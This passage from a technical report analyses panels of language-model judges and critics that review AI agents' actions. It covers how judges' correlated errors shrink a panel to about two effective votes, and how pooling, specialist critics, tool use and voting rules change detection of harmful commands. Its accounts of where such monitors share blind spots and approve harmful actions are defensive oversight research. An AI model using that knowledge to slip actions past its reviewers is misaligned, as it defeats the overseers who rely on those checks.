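Many of Kohli's items are debatable. A third of them came from the items people disagreed on most, and that third includes 36 of the 51 items that the whole panel got wrong. On those 51, an average of 35% of people chose the panel's answer, so some of the "errors" are minority readings. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06.

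The tasks are also very different from reviewing an agent. The closest is RewardBench, in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers, and there the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes. A reviewer of agent actions reads a longer record and may be able to look things up, which could make its errors more or less similar to those of other reviewers. Judges from different companies will still miss the same faults if they all lack the same evidence.

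Comparing the panel with its best member is somewhat harsh, because nobody knows which member is best until someone has marked the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. The average member scored 67.5% on MNLI, so a designer with no marked cases would have gained an average of 4.5 points by using the panel instead of picking a judge at random. A designer with marked cases can pick the best judge, and on SNLI adding the other eight would have lowered the score by 6.5 points.

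Verga and colleagues, whose 2024 work made panels of judges popular, mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, not with the average individual judge as Kohli says. Much of the panel's advantage disappeared when they told GPT-4 not to overthink, which raised its agreement with human graders from 0.627 to 0.725. Their figures for individual members fit Kohli's result quite well. On TriviaQA, the panel scored 0.906 and its best member 0.902, and on HotpotQA the panel scored 0.867, slightly below the 0.873 of Claude 3 Haiku alone. But the panel beat every member at ranking chatbots, where its correlation with public votes was 0.917, against 0.883 for the best member. The best member also varied between question sets, so the panel was a reasonable choice for anyone who could not tell in advance which judge to trust.

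A larger panel has much the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on samples from the same three collections and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. That figure applies to verdicts that are simply right or wrong. They also found that when the panel is meant to reproduce how people's opinions divide, the same 32 judges come as close as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

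### What an average correlation leaves out

The shared-opinion example has almost the same average correlation as Kohli's MNLI panel, but the results are quite different. In the example, the majority is right 82% of the time, and all nine judges are wrong together on about 12% of cases. In Kohli's panel, the majority was right only 72% of the time, even though the judges were all wrong together on just 5% of cases. The real judges' slightly lower individual accuracy explains only a small part of the difference. Kohli's panel also had more cases where most judges were wrong and a few were right, and a majority vote gets those cases wrong too.

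*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them fail. For example, suppose three judges decide four cases, and each judge is wrong on two of them. In one arrangement, a different judge errs alone on each of the first three cases and all three err on the fourth, so the majority is right on three cases. In another, nobody errs on the first case and a different pair errs on each of the others, so the majority is right on only one. The correlation between any two judges is zero in both arrangements.

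How often all members fail on the same problem limits a panel's accuracy, because no vote can choose a correct answer that nobody gave. Chen measured this rate on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from their pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

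The form of the question also matters. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and for every question at least one model chose the correct answer. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same ten questions. When there are only a few options, some model will often pick the right one by luck. A panel that chooses between "approve" and "refuse" has the same weakness, so a correct verdict from one member does not prove that it found the fault.

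### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

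Shared origins explain some of this. On the Hugging Face data, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared company. The rate was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model, and 2.2 points higher for models from the same company.

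*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right, so the paper's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

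One possible explanation is that stronger models get the easy questions right and miss the same few questions with tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and may attract better models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main cause. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on the economics of expert services, summarizes research that attributes the similarity to shared training text, shared methods of alignment training, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. It also cites Gorecki and Hardt, who found that models still differ enough that few people are turned down by all of them. Nobody has yet isolated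 one cause, which would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the trend. Kohli's panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers held 1.93 effective votes, while seven-judge panels from the same pool averaged 2.09. When Li and colleagues searched for better panels among their 32 judges, the swaps that helped replaced models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy with models ranked fifteenth or lower, because the strongest models had been duplicating one another.

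Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent votes. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

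### Choosing by developer, then by measured errors

A panel gains more from adding different models than from adding copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that thirty answers from the same model were typically worth between 1.1 and 1.3 independent ones. Chen compared repeated answers from the best single model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the repeated answers and 0.42 among the different models. At those correlations, a panel of three has 1.15 effective votes if it repeats one model and 1.63 if it uses different models. In Chen's comparison of three-answer panels, the mixed panel was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data.

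The gain depended on the models being about equally good, since two weak judges can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 possible groups of three from Chen's pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones.

Using judges from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors, either. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that used a Gemma model from Google to audit Qwen models from Alibaba because it was expected to share fewer errors with them. But the Gemma judge and the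 larger Qwen judge made more similar errors than the two Qwen models of different sizes did.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may still do little good. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, which for a panel corresponds to two judges approving the same harmful action. If the judges' miss rates are p and q and the correlation between their misses is r, the rate at which both miss is:

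p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, 4% of harmful actions would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Replacing one judge with another that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2% if the new judge also misses 20%. If the new judge misses 26%, 9.8% get past both again.

Gorbett and colleagues found roughly this in 15 open models from five families. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models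 were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

For agent actions, the figures from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between auto mode's misses and the human testers' misses. That is lower than the correlation between any two judges in Kohli's panel. But the testers missed so many commands that their independence helped very little.

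The judges should also differ from the agent they review. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model from Meta 67% correct. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Neither study covered agent actions, but the same risk arises in Claude Code, where a Claude model reviews another Claude model's actions.

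A sensible way to build a panel is to start with capable judges from different developers, run them all on cases with known correct verdicts, and replace those that duplicate others. Li and colleagues tried this kind of selection on panels of five and seven, starting with the most accurate judges and swapping at most two. In all eight tests, the swaps made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. The fact-checking study found a similar pattern, though it compared only six arrangements. The arrangement whose errors least resembled those of the judge it replaced gained 10 points, while the one whose errors were most similar to its judge's gained 3.

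Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items. A panel that reviews agents needs a separate calculation for harmful actions, because a figure for all cases mixes shared misses with shared false alarms. Counting the harmful actions that every judge approves is also useful, because the average correlation does not show how many there are. A count of zero in a small set is only mildly reassuring. Chen found no question that every model got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

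Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for cases that nobody has marked. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is smaller than another and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that do so share an error. A panel's designer could use the same check by asking judges whether a command stays within the user's request and, separately, whether it goes beyond it. The check finds only errors that lead to contradictions. Two judges who consistently but wrongly believe that the user authorised a deletion will pass it, so someone still has to establish what the user meant.

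## Giving critics different jobs and pooling what they find

A majority vote discards a fault that only one of three critics notices, but that fault can decide the case when the critics pool their findings. A critic is therefore useful if it finds some faults that the others miss, even if it finds the same faults as they do in most cases.

Suppose each of three critics notices 40% of faults of a certain kind. If they work independently, at least one notices a given fault 78% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while a majority notices it 35% of the time, as worked out earlier. If they copy one shared opinion on 39% of cases, as in the earlier example, at least one notices 63% of the faults and a majority notices 37%. Pooling still finds 23 percentage points more of the faults than a single critic does, while voting finds slightly fewer.

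These figures are upper limits, reached only if the judge accepts every true report. Pooling also collects the critics' false alarms, which the judge has to filter out.

### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Some errors changed a statement, and others removed something a reader needs, such as the explanation of how the researchers calculated their main measure. Several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model checked which of their comments matched a planted error.

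| Reviewers | Errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Weakest system (Reviewer3) | 30 |
| Best system (GPT-5.5) | 71 |
| All general-purpose models together | 91 |
| All systems together | 93 |

Pooling the systems' findings caught 22 more errors than the best system caught alone, although the systems clearly missed some of the same errors. If their misses had been independent and the 100 planted errors had been equally hard to spot, together they would almost certainly have caught them all.

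A reviewer that catches fewer errors than others can still be valuable if it catches ones they miss. Refine.ink caught 57 errors, fewer than five of the other systems did, but it caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system. It cost $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeats found nothing new, though that may not hold elsewhere. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents report with those that maintainers later fixed. All the runs of one model together found 26.7% of the bugs, more than any single run did.

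The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the disclosures about registering the study in advance and the statement that the paper reported all measures. None of the systems flagged the possibility of unreported measures, which a careful reviewer would ask about because researchers can test many measures and publish only those that worked.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The systems on the leaderboard made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, and nobody has established how many were correct. The planted errors may also differ from those in real papers, and Litvak checked only some of the matches by hand.

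### Critics that run on different models

A panel's designer can make critics differ by changing the model, the instruction, or the evidence and tools. A model with different training may produce different findings from the same material. A different instruction can direct a critic to a question that a general reviewer would skip. Different evidence can expose a fault that nobody could find in the original material.

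*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the first option on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 came within about four percentage points of the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

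Mixing models can help more when each has produced many comments. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) compares models' comments on research papers with those of human reviewers. Two models separately raised 38.7% and 42.3% of the issues that the human reviewers raised, and together they raised 53.5%. With a pool of 512 candidate comments, one model covered 44.9% of the issues and a mix of two covered 76.4%. Only 12.8% of the comments in the single-model pool were unique.

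Adding more models soon stops helping much. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, a set of 265 real code changes that left a security flaw in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight agents each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and together they found 91.3%. The top three together found about nine in ten, and the weakest four added only one flaw to what the top four had found. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent.

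### Critics with narrower instructions

A narrow job can make a critic more thorough. *VSpector* (2026) describes a system that checks processor designs against their written specifications. Checking one rule at a time found 73 bugs, while checking a whole section at once found only 34 of them. The comparison is biased towards the narrow method because the researchers chose sections where it had already found bugs. Those sections contained 1,138 rules, about twelve per section, and the narrow method needed a separate check for each rule.

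Changing a model's instructions can affect what it finds more than switching to a different model. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), changing the prompt produced about twice as much variety in the failures found as changing the model. Kohli found that rewording a prompt made almost no difference, but Kohli's prompts all asked the same question, while the prompts in the microservice study gave the models different strategies. With one highly structured prompt in that study, however, every model found exactly the same failures.

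More varied critics don't necessarily find more real faults. Telling a model to act as an expert mainly changes its style, according to *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), which covers 38 expert roles. Giving it a detailed procedure can help more. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the effect of 37 sets of security instructions varied widely with the type of flaw and the model, but refining them increased the number of fully correct detections by up to eight times.

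### Specialists compared with general critics

In studies that also measure computation, specialist critics rarely do much better than general ones. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) tested a code reviewer with 18 specialists, each responsible for one aspect of quality, against a single model given all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. The specialists used 29 times as many tokens, but their reviews were fully accurate 48.6% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the single model.

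They also tried specialists that each had a tool for their own aspect. These specialists' reviews were fully accurate more often than those of a single agent with all the tools (74.9% against 63.6%), but fewer of them included a request for a concrete improvement (79.6% against 97.8%). All of these systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The measures describe the quality of the comments, not how many faults the reviewers missed.

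Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and tested a Google tool that reviews a design in five stages with different roles. The tool's final report contained 44.9% of the defects, while a single general review found 50.4%. Three general reviews pooled together found 54.4% and took 5.8 minutes of machine time, compared with 9.4 for the five stages. Counting the separate stage reports as well raised the tool's figure to 52.0%, so some of its shortfall arose when it merged its findings.

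*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison at equal cost. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and the rest were found later. The table shows how often the bug appeared among a review's top five comments. GPT-5.6 Sol did all the reviews except those in the last row, which used a mix of models.

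| Arrangement | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found later | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50 and $2.03 |
| One review, with a prompt to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.36 and $1.81 |
| Specialists with different directions to explore | 61.9% | 55.0% | $5.24 and $7.63 |
| Three general reviews by one model, combined | 68.0% | 53.6% | $5.14 and $7.48 |
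| Three general reviews by different models, combined | 66.8% | 52.8% | $5.57 and $6.91 |

The specialists cost about the same as three general reviews by one model. They did six points worse on bugs that people had caught in review and 1.4 points better on bugs found later. A single reviewer asked to be comprehensive did about as well as any panel, at roughly a quarter of the cost. But that prompt made little difference to Claude Opus 5, which already reported more findings.

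Specialist security systems have both raised and lowered detection rates. On SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code system raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points and found six of the flaws that all eight general agents had missed, but at about ten times the cost. *TitanCA* (2026) describes a pipeline of specialists that was better than a single model at finding vulnerabilities, but it reports on use in practice and did not test the two at equal cost.

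None of these comparisons tested critics on an agent's proposed actions, and most gave the specialists the same material as the general critics. A designer should therefore start with one comprehensive critic and add a specialist only when tests show that it catches problems the first critic misses.

### Critics that see different evidence

The case for a specialist is stronger when it has evidence that the others lack. Some of Farrag's planted defects were omissions, like the errors that every system in Litvak's study missed. In each, the design document left out something the user and the agent had agreed on in conversation. A reviewer that saw only the document found 62.4% of these omissions, and the same model found 94.8% when it also saw the conversation. The conversation made almost no difference for defects that were visible in the document itself.

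Giving a reviewer the conversation helped far more than repeating the review without it. In 140 cases, two reviews without the conversation had missed an omission. A third review without the conversation found the omission in 11 of those cases, while a review with the conversation found it in 121. These conversations stated each decision clearly, so real ones may help less.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that estimated interest rates between known points using a method that was wrong for its field, though nothing in the code revealed this. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a concern about sorting but passed the method. A critic with access to the field's conventions might have caught the error.

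Shared evidence can also mislead a whole panel. In one CRBugBench case, every model approved a faulty condition because it read in a code comment and the programmer's description that the condition worked as intended. A designer could withhold such descriptions from one critic, much as auto mode withholds the agent's prose from its reviewer.

### Judges and critics that use tools

Tools let a reviewer collect evidence instead of relying on what it receives. You et al. call a judge that runs checks and uses the results in its ruling an "agentic judge". After each check, it records the result and decides whether it needs another. Some judges follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others choose the next step based on each result.

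Such a judge might review code by running the tests, inspecting the files the program produced and opening the finished application to see whether it works. It might check a factual claim by retrieving the document the claim relies on. A judge that only reads an agent's account of its work would have to guess whether the tests passed.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole code repository and let it run code. The reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

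In the November version of the survey by You and colleagues, the gains of agentic judges over ordinary ones are uneven. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, TIR-Judge, an agentic judge that runs code, scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best ordinary reasoning judge. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge 67.7%. The four other agentic judges scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench, well below all three ordinary judges.

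These comparisons mix different models, so they don't isolate the effect of tools. The judges also choose between two finished answers, a task in which inspecting files or querying a server helps little. Reviewing an agent's work depends much more on evidence from files and servers.

Reviewers also don't always use the tools they have. On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that agents ran code in only 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents settled some cases by running code. In one, Claude Opus 5 installed the software needed to build a project and proved that a file was missing from the published version.

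A specialist's instructions should therefore name the check it must run. You et al. warn that tools can expose a judge to prompt injection and cause unintended side effects. A critic that checks agents' actions needs read-only access, because it can't safely test a deletion by carrying it out.

### What three specialists report to the judge

In the branch-deletion case, each of the three specialists could report a claim, the evidence for it and a severity, which describes the harm if the claim is true and the judge approves the command anyway.

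| | Authorisation critic | Reversibility critic | Security critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the user ask the agent to delete these branches from the server? | Could anyone restore what the command deletes? | Does the command expose secrets or weaken a safeguard, and did an attacker's text prompt it? |
| Sees | User's messages, project rules, the command | The command, read-only access to the repository | The command, the files and tool results the agent read |
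| Claim | The command goes beyond the request | Three of the twelve branches hold work that exists nowhere else on the server | No fault found |
| Evidence | The user's words, "clean up old branches", which mention neither the server nor any branch by name | The three branch names and the query that found their unmerged work | A list of the checks it made |
| Severity | High: colleagues share these branches | High: the loss may be permanent | None |

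The judge can compare the authorisation claim with the user's message and rerun the reversibility critic's query. The reversibility critic should also state what it could not check, such as whether a colleague has a copy of the missing work. The security critic lists its checks so that the judge can tell whether it looked for problems and found none, or did not look.

The judge needs this evidence because some critics nearly always report a problem. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a reviewer that found no problems in only five of 111 calls, even though its instructions said that most reviews should find none. Nobody established how many of its findings were real, but an objection from such a reviewer is weak evidence by itself.

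A claim must explain what would go wrong as well as name the right place. In 68% of the misses on SecPRBench, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. In one case, a change to the program curl left a request pointing to memory that the program had already released. All eight agents raised a concern about the right file, but several misdiagnosed the flaw, and four said the program failed to release the memory. Yang and colleagues gave credit only if a finding explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition it breaks.

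For agent actions, an equivalent report would name the part of the command that causes harm, what it would affect, and which permission or safeguard is missing. A comment such as "This deletion looks risky" gives the judge nothing to check. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) similarly requires critics that read coding agents' logs to give specific evidence for every error they report. Farrag suggests labelling each finding with the material needed to verify it, such as two passages in a document or a decision in a conversation.

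Severity ratings help the judge decide what to check first, but they are weak evidence that a claim is true. In Song's study, reviewers from other developers rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Some of those false alarms may have been real defects that Song had not planted. The order of a critic's findings may be more useful. On CRBugBench, 89% of the reviews that found the known bug listed it among their first three findings.

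## Turning the critics' reports into one verdict

A panel can reach a verdict by counting its critics' objections, or by having a judge read them and work out which are true. Counting takes almost no work, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasively the objections are written. When all the critics do the same job, a judge will struggle to do better than a count. But when they do different jobs, only one critic may be in a position to object, so the number of objections is of little use in reaching a verdict.

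### Counting objections

Suppose five critics each look for any kind of harm, and each catches 70% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table compares a single critic with the panel under three counting rules. The critics either make independent errors or, as in the earlier example, copy one shared opinion on 39% of cases.

| Rule | Harmful caught, independent | Harmless blocked, independent | Harmful caught, shared opinion | Harmless blocked, shared opinion |
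|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 70.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 2.0% |
| Block on any flag | 99.8% | 9.6% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| Block on two or more flags | 96.9% | 0.4% | 86.4% | 1.0% |
| Block on a majority | 83.7% | under 0.01% | 78.4% | 0.8% |

If one flag is enough to block an action, a harmful action gets through only when all five critics miss it. If the critics are independent, this happens 0.24% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). But a harmless action gets through only if none of the five flags it, which happens just 90.4% of the time (0.98 to the fifth power). If the critics share an opinion on 39% of cases, they amount to one critic on those cases, and the rule catches 88.2% of harmful actions (0.39 × 70% + 0.61 × 99.8%).

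Shared errors also raise the majority rule's false-alarm rate from almost zero to 0.8%. If the five critics erred independently, three of them would hardly ever flag the same harmless action, but when the shared opinion is wrong, all five flag it.

The best rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose critics with the shared opinion review 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Blocking an action when a majority flags it catches 78 harmful actions and blocks 78 harmless ones. Requiring only two flags catches eight more harmful actions and blocks 23 more harmless ones, or about three extra false alarms for each extra catch. Requiring only one flag catches fewer than two more harmful actions but blocks another 557 harmless ones. Going from two flags to one is worthwhile only if a miss does more damage than about 320 false alarms, which may be true of wiping a company's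 database but not of most things an agent does.

These calculations assume that all the critics could have noticed the same fault. If only one specialist can see a kind of fault, a rule that requires two flags will miss every instance of it. Blocking on any single flag would catch those faults, but every specialist's false alarms would also cause blocks.

### Giving some votes more weight

When judges differ in accuracy, giving the better ones more weight can improve the verdict. If judges err independently and are equally reliable on harmful and harmless cases, the ideal weight for a judge that is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better judge outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three.

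A more detailed version weighs flags and silences separately. In the five-critic example, a critic is 35 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one (70% / 2%), so each flag multiplies the odds of harm by 35. Each silence multiplies them by about 0.31 (30% / 98%). If one action in 100 is harmful, three flags and two silences raise the probability of harm to 98%. One flag and four silences lower it to 0.3%, below the initial 1%.

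To use these weights, a designer has to know each judge's error rates. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates them without needing to know the correct answers. In its simplest form, it takes the majority verdicts as provisional answers, measures each judge against them, reweights the votes to get better provisional answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. But if most judges make the same mistake, the provisional answers contain it too, so the judges who made it look accurate and those who avoided it look unreliable.

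Weighted votes also overstate the evidence from agreement. If all five critics flag an action, the calculation that treats them as independent multiplies the odds of harm by more than 52 million. After accounting for the shared opinion, the correct multiplier is 48 and the probability of harm is only about 33%, because the five flags are often one opinion repeated. If three critics flag the action and two don't, the probability is still 98%, since critics who disagree cannot be copying each other. Real judges don't copy so neatly, but the example shows that a split panel can provide stronger evidence than a unanimous one, a result that no weighted count of flags can produce.

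*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) builds this kind of dependence into the rule. Its model has one number for each judge's tendency to vote a particular way and one for each pair's tendency to vote alike. If the pairs' tendencies are the same for both kinds of case (here, harmful and harmless), the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, agreement between two particular judges is itself evidence about which kind of case it is. The paper proves that the error rate of ordinary weighted voting can then stay above a fixed level however many judges are added, even when every judge is better than chance and the best rule's error rate falls towards zero.

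They tested the rules with ten judges, including Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models, on three yes-or-no tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Pairs behave alike on both kinds of case | Pairs may behave differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

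Ordinary weights helped a lot with summaries and very little elsewhere, which mostly fits Kohli's finding that weighting judges by accuracy made almost no difference. Allowing for dependence between judges added another 7 to 10 percentage points. This gain is consistent with Kohli's finding because Kohli's weights corrected for how often each judge was wrong, but not for which judges were wrong together.

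The gain may be hard to reproduce for agents. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their models to between 1,000 and 3,000 cases per task. Those cases didn't need correct answers, but they had to include many from each class. If one agent action in 100 is harmful, 3,000 actions contain about 30 harmful ones, far too few to learn how 45 pairs of judges behave on them. A panel of three has only three pairs and would need less data. And if every judge approves a harmful action exactly as it would a harmless one, a model can't detect the harm from their votes.

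Judges can also err together because something irrelevant, such as the length of an answer, sways them all. The method in *From Many Voices to One* estimates such influences along with the correlations between judges, and it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%.

Any of these rules should also have to outperform the best single judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an evaluation of a support system for pediatricians in which panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge.

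### Scores from a broken judge

Some panels average their judges' scores, so one malfunction can decide the result. Suppose two judges rate an action's danger at 8 and 9 out of 10, but the software can't read the third judge's reply and records a 0. The average is 5.7, so a panel that blocks at 7 would let the action through. It would block the action if it used the median, or middle score, which is 8.

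*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) recommends a kind of median for this reason. On one of its test sets, 0.6% of the judges' replies were unreadable. On another, 3.4% were, and the smallest judge gave an unreadable reply a third of the time. When judges score several qualities at once, the paper uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. It reduces the influence of a judge whose scores look normal one by one but make an odd combination.

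In tests where some judges' scores were deliberately corrupted, the geometric median did about 19% better than the average when the corruption produced odd combinations of scores, and far better when it produced wildly extreme ones. Averaging worked better when judges were merely imprecise. With three judges, a median can withstand one broken judge but not two.

When an odd number of judges vote to approve or refuse, the median is the same as the majority verdict, so using it adds nothing. The median is also a poor way to combine specialists' severity ratings, because it discards a lone outlier that may come from the only critic with access to the repository.

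### Judges who approve too readily

Taking the median doesn't correct a bias that all the judges share, and many judges are biased towards approval. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. People had checked the feedback from six of those models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

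Jain and colleagues then let a minority of the panel reject a piece of feedback. When four objections out of 14 were enough, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the panel would catch 23 of them and wrongly reject 42 valid ones, while Gemini would catch 40 and wrongly reject 150.

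The veto therefore improved on a majority vote, but it still missed more than two thirds of the faults. The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may object more readily. The threshold of four came from comparing thresholds on feedback that people had already checked, so a different panel would need its own.

Their experiment also shows why a counting rule has to cover missing verdicts. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because the judge had not followed the required format. The majority rule accepted feedback only if eight of the 14 judges called it valid, so every missing verdict counted as an objection. As a result, the panel's estimate of the share of valid feedback from one model was off by 14.8%. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts, the largest such error fell to 4.8%.

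The veto rule counted only objections, so missing verdicts barely affected it. That suits a benchmark but is dangerous in a safety panel, where a critic that crashes would count as approving. The panel should rerun the critic or, if that fails, refuse or escalate.

Jain and colleagues did better still by correcting for the judges' leniency. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid work and 80% of invalid work. If it accepts 94.8% of what an agent produces, then about 92.5% of that work is valid, because 0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 80% = 94.8%. When they calibrated the correction with human-checked feedback from five models, the largest error fell to 1.2%. The correction estimates how often an agent is right overall, but it can't identify which of its actions are wrong.

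### What a judge can add to a count

A judge that reads the critics' objections can dismiss the false ones, but it will also dismiss some correct ones. In the five-critic example with the shared opinion, suppose a judge examines every action that at least one critic flags. To do as well as a rule that blocks every action flagged by at least two critics, the judge would have to accept 98% of the correct flags and dismiss 85% of the false ones. A panel of interchangeable critics may well do better without a judge.

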